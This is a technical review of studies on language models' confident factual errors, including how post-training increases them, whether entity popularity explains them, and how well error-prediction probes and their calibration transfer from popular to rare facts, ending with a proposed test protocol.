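In September 2026, Huang and colleagues examined errors that models made in free answers. They used 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, and called a wrong answer a confident error if the *n*-th root of its probability was at least 0.95. For a sample of these errors, they looked up where the first token of the true answer ranked among all the tokens the model could have produced:

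| Model | Questions | Median rank of the true answer's first token | Share outside the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | PopQA | 42 | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 6 | 8% |
| Qwen3 8B | PopQA | 16 | 19% |
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 5 | 6% |

On trivia questions, the true answer often ranked close behind the model's wrong one. On PopQA, where most facts are rarer, it usually didn't, so a method that tries the model's second or third choice would seldom find it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models lack these facts, but rank 42 is still near the top of a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. That rank may reflect partial knowledge, or only that the token begins many names.

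They also sorted the wrong answers in 500 confident errors. About 44% were close neighbours in the same topic, such as Ian Fleming for John le Carré. Another 32% were better-known or more typical examples, such as Saskatoon for Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan. About 15% were prominent contemporaries. These groups overlap somewhat, since Fleming is arguably also the more famous novelist, but fame alone seems to account for a minority of cases. It doesn't explain why Mistral 7B named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with a score of 0.992, since George Lucas is well known too.

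### What post-training changes

Huang and colleagues compared five models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They found 10 to 35 times as many confident errors afterwards, while confident correct answers increased much less. Before post-training, Mistral 7B gave 2,475 answers with a score of at least 0.95, and 96% of them were right. Afterwards it gave 5,499 such answers, and 75% were right.

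They also followed a version of Llama 3.1 8B through each stage of its post-training. The first stage trains the model on example answers, the second on pairs of answers in which one is preferred, and the third on tasks whose results a program can check. Entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability over more candidates.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of answers scoring at least 0.95 that are right | Entropy of the first token |
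|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 63 | 96% | 3.63 |
| Example answers | 258 | 92% | 2.82 |
| Preferred answers | 621 | 88% | 2.15 |
| Checkable tasks | 852 | 87% | 1.94 |

Answers stayed at about three tokens throughout, so length can't explain much of the change. The falling entropy fits the sharpening in the Fellini example, where probability shifts from the other candidates to one. The drop in entropy is also a reason to recheck any predictor based on token probabilities after each round of training.

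The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The paper's tables give either 97 or 63 confident errors for Mistral 7B before post-training, and either 1,366 or 1,630 afterwards. They also differ on whether its accuracy went up or down.

The cause of the increase in confident errors is also less settled than Huang and colleagues suggest. They attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, because it persists when they remove the chat format from the prompt. But by their counts, removing the format eliminates about half of the increase for Mistral 7B, two thirds for Qwen3 8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B, so most of the increase in the Qwen and Llama models depends on the format.

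Sampling more answers doesn't help much with these errors. At a common temperature of 0.7, Mistral 7B repeated the same wrong answer in 68% of cases and gave the right one in 7%. Among its high-scoring answers, agreement between samples separated right from wrong only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.535).

### Studies in which popularity explained little

Two other studies tested popularity and found that it didn't account for their models' errors. For *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 7B for the same facts in several wordings and kept those it got right in one wording and wrong in another. They sorted about 200 errors by hand into wrong entities, expressions of uncertainty and irrelevant text. Wrong entities made up just over half of the errors at every level of subject popularity, from under 10,000 page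 views a year to over a million.

This is weak evidence against the idea that models substitute popular answers for facts they lack, because the model had learned all of these facts. Jiang and colleagues also measured the subject's popularity, not the wrong answer's, and didn't relate either to confidence. A model could name a wrong entity as often for famous subjects as for obscure ones, and that entity could still always be well known.

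The other study, *The Detectability Gap* (September 2026), is about errors that a model repeats. Darshan, A and colleagues sampled three answers to each question and separated errors where most samples agreed from errors where they differed. For example, one model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays. On PopQA, the subject's popularity predicted which errors the model would repeat with an AUROC of 0.41, so the researchers rejected popularity as an explanation.

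The 0.41 may come from a diffusion model, in which case it may not apply to the models that most people use. The study covers two ordinary language models, which write from left to right, and two diffusion models, which start from a masked answer and fill it in over many steps. Darshan and colleagues don't name the model behind the 0.41, but the neighbouring analyses use LLaDA, a diffusion model. LLaDA's confidence on PopQA averaged 0.964 for correct answers and 0.965 for wrong ones, so its confidence doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct.

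An AUROC of 0.41 means that the model repeated errors somewhat more often when the subject was less popular, so it doesn't show that popularity is irrelevant either. If the test used all 650 or so PopQA questions that LLaDA got wrong, a value that far below 0.5 is unlikely to be due to chance. Like the 2024 study, the test measures the popularity of the subject, not of the answer. Noto is an obscure subject, but baseball is a very well-known answer.

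A comparison between models in the same study is stronger evidence against explaining these errors by popularity alone. LLaDA and Dream, the other diffusion model, had 347 wrong answers in common. On 181 of those questions, LLaDA mostly repeated one answer while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. Both models were asked about the same subjects, so the difference must come from the models or from how they generate text.

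### What the correlations leave open

Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and that Wikipedia counts are only a proxy for counts in the models' training data. Some of their correlations could also come from how they score names rather than from a preference for popular answers. They average the probabilities of all the tokens in a name, and the later tokens of a famous name are easier to predict. In the example above, "Federico" and "Marco" both had a probability of 0.60, but the full names scored 0.84 and 0.62. Wrong answers with popular names could therefore get higher scores even if the model were no more inclined to choose them. Holding co-occurrence and the subject's popularity fixed doesn't rule this out. Repeating the analysis with only the first token's probability would be an easy check.

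Showing that popularity causes confident errors would require an experiment on the training text. Kandpal and colleagues showed that deleting documents about a fact lowers accuracy on it. A similar experiment could add documents that mention a director but not the film in question, retrain the model, and measure how likely it is to give that director as a wrong answer, and how confidently, compared with before.

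A predictor can use the correlation whatever its cause, but only if the correlation holds for the questions the predictor is used on. Co-occurrence and confidence were no longer correlated for the basketball players' birthplaces.

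## What transfer experiments show about predictors on rarer facts

In a transfer experiment, researchers fit a predictor on one set of questions and apply it unchanged to another. How well it does on the second set depends on whether the predictor picked up a sign that the model has learned a fact, or picked up only a rule such as "the model usually misses questions about this relation".

### What the question alone gives away

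A predictor can be useful even if it only learns which relations a model tends to get right. If the model gets most capitals right and most people's professions wrong, a predictor that recognises the relation from the question's wording can give good probabilities without access to the model's activations. It keeps working as long as users ask about the same relations and the model's accuracy on each stays the same.

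Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, estimated how much of a probe's success such rules could explain. They asked Llama 3 8B a set of questions and recorded which ones it answered correctly. They then ran the same questions through Sentence-BERT, a separate 22.7-million-parameter model that turns a sentence into a vector summarising its meaning, and trained a small neural network to predict from those vectors which questions Llama would get right. They call this network's score, measured as AUROC or accuracy, the Approximate Question-side Effect. Sentence-BERT has no access to Llama and is too small to store many facts, so the network's predictions have to rely on the question's topic and form. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design on Llama's own activations just before it answers.

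Seo and colleagues' clearest results come from ParaRel, a set of about 25,000 questions in 31 domains, which correspond roughly to relations such as a person's field of work. They trained on 15 domains and tested both on new questions from those domains and on questions from the other 16.

| Model | Test questions | AUROC, question only | AUROC, activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Domains seen in training | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
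| Llama 3 8B | New domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Llama 3 70B | Domains seen in training | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3 70B | New domains | 0.533 | 0.687 | 0.154 |

On domains seen in training, a predictor without access to Llama's activations did almost as well as one that used them. This is possible because Llama got nearly all questions right in some domains and nearly all wrong in others. Some of that contrast comes from the grading. For example, the only accepted field of work for Daniel Bernoulli is physics, so "mathematics" counts as wrong although he was also a mathematician. A predictor that gives every field-of-work question a low score will match such labels well but reject many true answers.

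The question-only predictor was nearly useless on new domains. Its yes-no predictions of whether the 8B model would answer correctly were right 55% of the time, while always predicting "correct" would have been right 60% of the time.

Shortcuts of this type have also inflated the scores of published detectors. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined ReDeEP, which detects errors in answers based on supplied documents, a different problem from recall. The test set mixes three tasks, and Llama 2 7B made errors in 86% of its answers to one of them, compared with about half of its answers to the others. A rule that flagged every answer to that task and no others had an AUROC of 0.71, close to the 0.73 and 0.75 of the two versions of ReDeEP. Within single tasks, the first version's AUROC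 was between 0.40 and 0.64.

### Relations missing from the training questions

A rare relation, such as a politician's district of birth, is unlikely to appear in a trivia set, so a predictor trained on trivia probably hasn't learned the model's average accuracy on it. The ParaRel results suggest that a probe will still rank answers better than chance on such a relation, but much worse than on relations it was trained on.

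The transfer experiments don't show whether the predicted probabilities still match the model's accuracy on rarer facts. Llama 3 8B was right on 60.5% of the questions from new domains and 54.3% of those from familiar ones, so the new domains were unfamiliar to the probe but not harder for the model. A predictor that gave every new question a probability of about 0.54 would have been slightly underconfident. On a tail relation where the model is right 10% of the time, the same prediction would be overconfident by 0.44. The two tests also used different questions, so AUROC may have fallen partly because right and wrong answers are harder to tell apart in the new domains, whatever the probe was trained on.

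A much simpler score held up better. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. For the 8B model, this score's AUROC was 0.692 on familiar domains and 0.731 on new ones, where it beat the probe. Without the instruction, the AUROC fell from 0.710 on familiar domains to 0.595 on new ones. Models often begin an answer with the subject's name or a word like "The", and the probabilities of those tokens reveal little about whether the model knows the fact. When asked to explain *Breaking Dawn*, the model normally starts with the title, but when it was limited to one word, its most likely first token was the beginning of "Twilight", the name of the series.

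Feeding both the one-word probabilities and the activations to the network raised the AUROC on new domains to 0.761. But the one-word probabilities, like other token probabilities, can mislead because a wrong answer can also start with a very probable token.

### Do the two contributions add up?

Seo and colleagues treat a probe's AUROC as the sum of a contribution from the question and a contribution from the model's awareness of its own knowledge. They calculate the second by subtracting the first from the AUROC. This difference grew from 0.062 to 0.128 on new domains, so they conclude that probes make more use of the model's own information once the shortcuts are gone.

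AUROCs don't add up this way. Two useless scores have an AUROC of 0.5 each, and their sum would be a perfect 1. Counting only the part above 0.5 avoids this problem, but the information in a question's wording can still overlap with the information in the model's activations. Suppose a score based on the wording and a score based on the activations rank answers identically, each with an AUROC of 0.8. Combining them also gives 0.8, so subtracting the wording's AUROC from the combined AUROC leaves zero for the activations, even though they rank answers just as well on their own.

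Activations have less room to improve a prediction when the question alone already predicts well. They can add at most 0.174 to a question-only score of 0.826, but up to 0.424 to a score of 0.576. For the 8B model, activations closed 35% of the gap to a perfect score on familiar domains and 30% on new ones. For the 70B model, they closed 28% and 33%. By this measure, the contribution of the activations hardly changed between familiar and new domains.

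The paper presents the subtraction as a special case of Shapley analysis, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. With two contributors, a Shapley value is the average of what one adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The subtraction gives only the second amount, because activations recorded after a question always contain information about the question.

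The difference didn't grow in every test either. When models wrote longer explanations of people, books and events, keeping the topics apart reduced it from 0.153 to 0.067 for the 8B model. The difference can also be too large if Sentence-BERT fails to capture information in the question that a larger text model would capture, such as how well known a name is. The ParaRel results show only that, on relations absent from training, Llama's activations contain useful information that Sentence-BERT's summary of the question lacks.

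### From trivia to people, cities and medals

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested their trained "probability that I know" on new tasks. It still distinguished questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Many of the new tasks, such as arithmetic and programming, didn't test factual recall, so the result suggests that calibration may also be poor on rare facts but doesn't measure it. The models were Anthropic's own, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues note that no code was released for repeating the work.

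Their own experiment used open models and mostly factual questions. They took the direction from wrong to right answers that they had found on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to three new sets of questions. These cover the birth years of 16,000 notable people, the countries of 10,000 cities, and the countries that won gold in particular Olympic events (9,000 questions). They did the same with their question-only predictor, whose only input is a summary of the question's text. Each cell of the table gives the probe's AUROC first and the question-only predictor's second.

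| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 / 0.852 | 0.722 / 0.630 | 0.732 / 0.663 | 0.680 / 0.623 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 / 0.759 | 0.708 / 0.583 | 0.880 / 0.672 | 0.770 / 0.568 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 / 0.807 | 0.800 / 0.723 | 0.842 / 0.708 | 0.586 / 0.622 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.735 / 0.790 | 0.825 / 0.709 | 0.879 / 0.663 | 0.638 / 0.601 |
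| Mistral 7B | 0.796 / 0.846 | 0.760 / 0.673 | 0.880 / 0.710 | 0.645 / 0.638 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 / 0.789 | 0.680 / 0.623 | 0.840 / 0.682 | 0.670 / 0.626 |

The question-only predictor beat the probe on trivia, but the probe did better in 17 of 18 comparisons on the new sets. So the activations contain information about the model's knowledge that carries over from trivia to other facts, which the trivia results alone would not have shown.

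The probe's advantage is smaller on birth years and medals than on cities. The paper's text reports a lead of 10 to 22 points over the best alternative on birth years, but the figures in its table give only 6 to 12. On medals, the probe was barely ahead for Mistral 7B and behind for Qwen.

A predictor can do well on the dataset it was trained on and still transfer poorly. A more flexible question-only predictor, built from decision trees, reached AUROCs of 0.834 to 0.898 on trivia, better than either method in the table, but only 0.516 to 0.619 on birth years, because more of what it had learned applied only to TriviaQA.

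This experiment can't measure overconfidence because the probe's score isn't a probability, but one result comes close. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also chose a cut-off on TriviaQA, above which they predicted a right answer, and applied it to the new datasets. For Ministral 8B on cities, the probe's AUROC was 0.840, but the predictions were 50.0% accurate. With a direction and cut-off fitted on cities, they were 77.4% accurate. On birth years, predictions fitted on TriviaQA were 51% to 64% accurate across the six models, compared with 65% to 79% for predictions fitted on birth years.

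These accuracies seem to be averages of the share of right answers judged right and the share of wrong answers judged wrong. Such an average is close to 0.5 when nearly every score falls on the same side of the cut-off. On a set of school mathematics problems, all six models had accuracies between 0.500 and 0.503, although they solved anywhere from 11% to 44% of the problems. The probe for cities would then have ranked the answers well while its scores as a whole had moved up or down. The published accuracies don't show the direction, so we can't tell from them whether the predictor accepted too many answers or too few.

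If the figures are such averages, pure label shift can't explain the failure, because the same cut-off would still catch the same shares of right and wrong answers. For Ministral, the predictor's accuracy fell from 0.670 on trivia to 0.500 on cities. Adjusting the scores for the model's new base accuracy would not have fixed this, because the scores themselves had changed.

### Moving probes to PopQA

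*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 3 November 2026) tested probes on three small chat models and three sets of questions: 800 from PopQA, the set of randomly drawn Wikidata facts, 800 from TriviaQA, and a new set of 784 called ConfabQA. For each model, Kazei fitted a logistic probe on each set, using activations from the end of the question, and applied it to the other two sets without refitting, which gives six transfers per model. The table shows how far the probe's yes-no predictions beat a baseline that always predicts the most common outcome.

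| Model | Average gain on the training set's own questions | Average gain after transfer | Transfers with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.9 points | 15.2 points | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.1 points | −7.0 points | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.7 points | −1.2 points | 3 of 6 |

Gemma's poor average comes from PopQA. The model's probes beat the simple strategy in all four transfers to the other two sets. On PopQA, always predicting failure would have been right about 80% of the time, but the probe fitted on trivia was right 46.8% of the time and the one fitted on ConfabQA 38.3%.

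These figures show that Gemma's probe was too optimistic, even though Kazei scored verdicts rather than probabilities. The trivia probe gave the wrong verdict on 53.2% of PopQA questions. Gemma answered only about 20% of them correctly, so even if the probe misjudged all of those, it must also have predicted success on at least another 33% or so that Gemma got wrong. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 42% for the ConfabQA probe, so that probe predicted success at least twice as often as Gemma succeeded.

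ConfabQA was poor training data for a probe tested on PopQA. About 62% of its questions concern events after the models' training data ended, and nearly all of those mention a year. A probe can learn to predict failure when a question mentions a recent year, which doesn't help with questions about an obscure film director. This may be why Llama's only failed transfer was also from ConfabQA to PopQA. The probe's predictions were 79.8% accurate there, while always predicting failure would have been 87.3% accurate. Llama's trivia probe did beat that baseline on PopQA.

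Llama's success may partly reflect the probe's ability to detect that the model was about to decline to answer. Llama declined 62.9% of the PopQA questions, and Kazei counted these refusals as failures. They make up about 72% of all its failures. Predicting a refusal is of little use, since the user will see it anyway. Kazei also ran the comparison without refusals, but only for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. On PopQA, in samples with equal numbers of successes and failures, removing refusals reduced the probe's lead over the best question-only classifier from 24.9 to 20.8 points. Most of Llama's signal therefore concerns whether answers are right or wrong, but this doesn't establish how much of that signal survives transfer.

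The same check was run on rare facts using PopQA, with refusals removed. In balanced samples, a classifier that saw only the question text predicted whether Qwen answered correctly with 75.9% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for the probe. For Llama, the classifier reached 61.6% and the probe 82.4%. PopQA has only 16 relations and one wording for each, so a classifier can easily learn rules about relations.

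Model size doesn't explain why Llama's probe does so much better. Qwen3 4B is larger than the Llama model, yet its probe's lead over the question-only classifier was 5.8 points with all answers included. The lead for Qwen3 1.7B was 4.4 points. Kazei attributes the gap to Meta's training of Llama 3 to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, which may have given the model a clearer internal record of which facts it has learned. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such training. Testing this idea would require training the same model with and without it.

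ConfabQA also contains 153 facts that Kazei classed as obscure, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Probes trained and tested only on these facts had little advantage over predictions from the question text. In balanced samples, the probes' average lead was 1.0 point for Qwen, 2.8 for Gemma and 12.3 for Llama. Llama missed only 38 of the 153 questions, so its balanced samples were small. When Kazei resampled individual questions, the range of plausible values for Llama's lead included zero.

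### Which signals carry over

The studies above differ in their models, questions and probes, so it is hard to tell which of these differences made a transfer succeed or fail. Srey, Wu and colleagues (June 2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input under the same conditions in *From Signals to Transfer*. They used seven question sets: TriviaQA, PopQA and the science set SciQ ask for short answers, two others ask for yes or no, and two are multiple choice. Each probe used about 1,000 questions, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and read signals recorded while the model generated its answer.

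The table gives average AUROCs for Qwen3 8B when the test set differed from the training set.

| Input to the probe | New set of the same type | New set of another type |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer's activations at the end of the answer | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| How each attention head divides its attention between the question and the answer so far | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Three numbers: two for how much activations differ between layers, one for the output's entropy | 0.760 | 0.746 |
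| Average probability of the most likely token | 0.585 | 0.571 |

When the probes were tested on the set they were trained on, the first three inputs had average AUROCs of 0.819, 0.824 and 0.756. Those averages cover five models, so the comparison is rough, but performance seems to drop little on another set of the same type. On a different type of set, the attention signal lost nearly all its predictive value, while the three-number summary performed almost as well as before. One explanation is that so few numbers can hold less detail specific to one set. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones, which fits this explanation.

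Gemma 3 12B showed the same broad pattern, but the individual inputs ranked in a considerably different order, so an input that transfers well in one model may not in another.

Some probes that take a single number as input appeared to do better after transfer. One such input, a measure of how activations vary across layers, had an average AUROC of 0.529 on its own training sets and 0.717 on new sets of the same type. Srey and colleagues attribute this to unstable signs. With one number, the probe mainly learns whether high values mean right or wrong answers. If it learns the wrong direction, an AUROC of 0.7 becomes 0.3. A probe trained on another set may get the direction right by chance, which would look like a gain from transfer.

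Better ranking didn't guarantee better calibration. On the probes' own training sets, the average ECE was lower for the three-number summary (0.154) than for the last layer's activations (0.216), although the activations ranked answers better. Srey and colleagues found the same mismatch between AUROC and ECE after transfer.

The transfers most relevant to rare facts are those from TriviaQA or SciQ to PopQA. The same-type average combines them with transfers in the opposite direction, between yes-no datasets, and between multiple-choice datasets. The average shows that probes can work on new questions in a familiar format, but it could mask a serious failure on PopQA.

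In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much worse transfer. They trained probes on one of five datasets, including sets of common misconceptions, commonsense questions and claims to verify, and tested them on the others. AUROCs ranged from 0.39, which is worse than chance, to 0.66. Training on several sets together raised the range to 0.73–0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. The probes judged answers that the researchers supplied rather than the model's own, so the results are limited evidence about recall. They suggest that variety in the training questions matters. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that the direction from TriviaQA, which covers many topics, transferred better than directions from cities, people or medals alone.

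Srey and colleagues also tested probes on claims in longer texts about people, artworks, books and other subjects. A probe trained on 256 claims from Qwen3 8B's biographies had an AUROC of 0.782 on other claims from the same set of biographies, but averaged 0.620 on eight other sets of claims. The entropy of the model's output, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.669 on the biographies and averaged 0.682 on the other sets. The model was more accurate on the new sets than on the training biographies, partly because the biographies were graded more strictly, so this is not a shift towards rarer facts. But it shows that a trained probe can do much better than a simple score on claims from the same set as its training data, and worse than that score on other sets.

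### Why changing the questions changes more than popularity

None of these experiments trains a predictor on popular entities and tests it on rare ones within the same relation. Kazei's transfer from TriviaQA to PopQA comes closest, but the two datasets also differ in their relations and in how easy the answers are to guess, and PopQA's questions follow 16 templates while TriviaQA's vary in wording. Gemma's probe may have failed because the facts were rarer, because it wasn't trained on those templates, or both.

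Such differences can also hide a problem. In the experiment with cities, the probe trained on trivia ranked answers about cities better than answers to trivia questions for five of the six models. Training on a different kind of question can't itself be an advantage, so the answers about cities must have been easier to rank.

One likely reason is that the entities in the test set vary in popularity. If a set contains both capitals and villages, a predictor can get a high AUROC just by tracking familiarity, even if it is useless for questions about villages. Neither the study of cities nor the one by Srey and colleagues breaks down its results by popularity, which would show whether this happened.

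A direct experiment would keep the relation and the wording fixed. The birth-year set suits this because it contains the same question about each of 16,000 people. Researchers could look up those people's page views and train only on the most popular. PopQA already includes page views. Kazei drew equal numbers of PopQA questions from five ranges of answer popularity, but the transfer results combine all five ranges.

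Even this design would not completely isolate popularity, because the obscure people may include more living athletes and fewer kings, so their birth years would be distributed differently. But if a probe fitted on famous people gave inflated scores to answers about obscure ones, an unfamiliar relation or template could not be the cause.

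## Testing a predictor on held-out popularity strata

Most summary figures average over all the questions, so they can hide how a predictor does on rare facts even when the test set includes them. The predictor in the label-shift example was calibrated on popular facts and overconfident by 0.40 on rare ones. Suppose someone tests it on 9,000 popular facts and 1,000 rare ones. It gives the high score, 0.923, to 7,440 answers, of which 6,660 (89.5%) are right. It gives the low score, 0.364, to the other 2,560, of which 740 (28.9%) are right. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.028 and 0.075, so the ECE over all questions is 0.744 × 0.028 + 0.256 × 0.075 = 0.04, compared with 0.40 on the rare questions alone.

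Refitting the probabilities to the whole test set would change them to 0.895 and 0.289 and reduce the overall ECE to zero. However, the predictor would still be overconfident by 0.34 on rare facts.

### Grouping loss

Grouping loss measures the kind of error that this refit leaves behind. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, start from a known way of splitting the Brier score into three parts. Let *S* be a question's score, *Q* its true chance of a right answer, and *C* the average of *Q* over all questions with the same score. Then:

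Brier score = mean of (*S* − *C*)² + mean of (*C* − *Q*)² + mean of *Q*(1 − *Q*)

The three terms are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. Calibration loss is zero when each score matches the average accuracy at that score. Grouping loss is zero when all questions with the same score have the same chance of success. Irreducible loss remains even for someone who knows every *Q*, because an answer with a 70% chance of being right is still either right or wrong.

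In the example where 10% of the questions are about rare facts, the Brier score is 0.124. Calibration loss contributes 0.002, grouping loss 0.015 and irreducible loss 0.108 (the sum is off by 0.001 because of rounding). Refitting the probabilities removes only the calibration loss. Rare facts account for almost 90% of the grouping loss.

This calculation assumes that only the score and the fact's popularity affect the chance of success. If the model also does better on some relations than on others, part of the 0.108 is really grouping loss. Dividing questions into groups gives only a lower bound on grouping loss, because it misses differences within each group.

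Small groups push the estimate the other way, making it too high. If 20 answers have the same score and each has a 0.5 probability of being correct, splitting them into two groups of ten gives a true grouping loss of zero. But the two groups' accuracies will differ by chance, and the naive estimate averages 0.0125. Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive a correction for this. They also choose the groups on one half of the data and measure them on the other.

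They also found more grouping loss on unfamiliar material. They took a text classifier trained on five topics from Yahoo Answers and tested it on those topics and on five new ones. They found grouping loss on the new topics but no evidence of it on the familiar ones. Image classifiers showed a similar pattern. So low grouping loss on questions like the training questions gives little reassurance about rare facts.

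### Subgroups in Mistral 7B

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) applied this analysis to language models in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They took about 10,000 facts from the YAGO knowledge base for each of three relations: people's birth years, founders of businesses and composers of music. They kept half of the questions for testing.

One of the confidence scores came from SelfCheckGPT, which asks the model the same question several times. A second model estimates the probability that each repeated answer contradicts the original one, and the confidence is one minus the average of these probabilities. For Mistral 7B, the calibration curve over about 5,000 birth-year questions was close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy.

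They then divided the people by how many Wikipedia pages link to them. Confidence matched accuracy better for people with many links and tended to be too high for people with few. Nationality made a bigger difference. Calibration was satisfactory for American and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. This comparison doesn't hold popularity fixed, so some of the gap may be because the Indian and Chinese people had fewer links.

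The table shows Mistral 7B's results by relation. It gives half the published values, because those add the squared errors for both outcomes, right and wrong, which makes them twice the Brier score used so far.

| Source of confidence | Relation | Brier score | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | Birth year | 0.057 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Repeated answers | Founder | 0.109 | 0.048 | 0.000 |
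| Repeated answers | Composer | 0.121 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Stated in words | Birth year | 0.751 | 0.695 | 0.002 |
| Stated in words | Founder | 0.803 | 0.719 | 0.004 |
| Stated in words | Composer | 0.642 | 0.473 | 0.048 |

The square root of the calibration loss gives a typical gap between confidence and accuracy. With repeated answers, this gap is about 0.08 for birth years but 0.22 for founders, so not every relation follows the near-diagonal curve. With stated confidence, the gap for birth years is 0.83. A gap that large almost certainly means the model got most of these birth years wrong while stating a confidence near 1.

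The grouping loss of 0.001 for birth years seems too small given the large differences between nationalities. A likely explanation is that Mistral gave inconsistent answers about most people, so most scores were correctly close to zero. There would then be few badly calibrated high scores, and they would hardly affect an average over all questions. Chen and colleagues show the subgroup results as curves, which makes it hard to tell how many answers each gap is based on.

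These results show that even a score with no training set of its own can be fairly well calibrated on average but overconfident about obscure people. Because SelfCheckGPT isn't fitted on questions with known answers, the results don't show how a predictor trained on popular facts performs on rare ones.

### The same comparison on newer models

The closest thing to a replication on recent models is an appendix to *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026). It divides PopQA's 14,267 questions into thirds by popularity and compares the top third with the bottom third. The models stated a confidence with each answer. When a model declined to answer, the researchers asked again for its best guess, so the analysis includes the questions it first declined.

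GPT-5 mini got 60% of the common facts right with an ECE of 0.073, and 30% of the rare ones with an ECE of 0.201. The older GPT-4o mini got 54% and 21% right, with ECEs of 0.264 and 0.479. If confidence exceeded accuracy in every bin, mean confidence fell by about 17 points for GPT-5 mini and 11 for GPT-4o mini, while accuracy fell by 30 and 33 points. The newer model's confidence therefore followed its accuracy more closely, but fell only a little over half as much.

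Zong and colleagues sorted the questions by the popularity of the answer, not the subject, so a question counted as popular can be about an obscure person. Popular answers are also easier to guess, which probably explains part of the difference in accuracy.

Within each catalogue, Ravikumar's test of recommendations also groups users by the popularity of an item they had chosen, which he hid from the models. For users in the less popular half of the toy catalogue, 28% of Mistral Large's recommendations existed in the catalogue, compared with 52% for the others. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the shares were 40% and 50%. Mean confidence hardly differed between the groups, but the ECE was higher for the less popular one, at 0.588 compared with 0.342 for Mistral and 0.349 compared with 0.238 for Claude. These figures are rough because, judging by the overall averages, only about 6% of the recommendations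 belong to the less popular group. For local businesses, the ECE differed by no more than about 0.04 between the groups.

### A test protocol

These studies don't fit a predictor on popular facts and test it on rare ones either. A test that does so could go like this:

1. Choose the popularity measure before looking at any results. Page views of the subject suit a test for users, who don't know the answer. The choice can reverse the order of the questions. In the data Ni and colleagues used, subjects get less popular from films to basketball players, while the correct answers get more popular.
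2. Divide the entities into several strata and draw the same number from each. Giordano and Razniewski needed this because only 5% of their entities had 50 or more Wikidata statements. A random sample of 600 would have contained about 30 of them, instead of the 200 they used.
3. Put each entity either in the training questions or in the test questions, never in both. Test rare entities on the relations used in training, then test popular and rare entities on new relations.
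4. Use only the popular strata for every choice that depends on the labels. This includes the probe's weights, the layer it reads, the function that turns scores into probabilities and any cut-off. Keep some popular entities aside for testing.
5. For each stratum, report the number of right and wrong answers, the accuracy, the mean prediction, the ECE and the AUROC.
6. Run the same test on a predictor that uses only popularity, and on one that uses only the question's text.

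Comparing only the most and least popular entities makes the contrast clearer but omits many entities. *ShadowBench* (2026), a set of questions for testing how well models forget chosen facts, compares the top 10% of entities by popularity with the bottom 10% of those that have at least 15 sentences of biography. One of its checks uses equal numbers of entities and questions in the two groups, so group size doesn't affect the comparison. The minimum biography length excludes the most obscure entities, and the comparison skips the middle 80%, which would include most entities that models recall only partly.

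Accuracy belongs in the results because it limits what any ranking can achieve. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models the symptoms of real patients and asked for a diagnosis. Eight small open models put the right disease first in at most 4.6% of cases of ultra-rare diseases. If a clinic accepted only the most confident 10% of those answers, at most 46% of them could be right, even with a perfect ranking, because the accuracy among accepted answers can't exceed the overall accuracy divided by the share accepted. One model in the study, Qwen 32B, had an AUROC of 0.90 on these cases, but its stated confidence was far too high.

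ECE can't replace AUROC either. In *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting false answers, the best-calibrated method had an AUROC of only 0.527.

### What the baselines add

The simplest baseline is a constant equal to the model's accuracy on popular facts. In the label-shift example, a constant 0.80 would be overconfident by 0.60 on rare facts. The actual predictor was overconfident by 0.40, so its scores fell a third as much as accuracy did.

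A popularity-only predictor learns how accuracy changes with page views among popular subjects and extends that trend to rare ones. Its AUROC within a narrow stratum will be close to 0.5, because the subjects there have similar page views. Its probabilities may still be closer to the model's average accuracy in that stratum than those of the probe, which uses the model's activations.

The question-only predictor shows how much of the ranking comes from relations and phrasing. *PARALLAX* (2026) applies this check to every detector with an AUROC above 0.85 and flags those that beat a text-only baseline by less than 0.05. It also resamples the test questions and treats the result as unreliable if the lower end of the 95% interval is below 0.80. It shuffles the test labels too, but this adds little because any fixed set of scores averages an AUROC of 0.5 against shuffled labels. Shuffling the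 training labels and repeating the whole fit, including the choice of layer, would be a stricter test.

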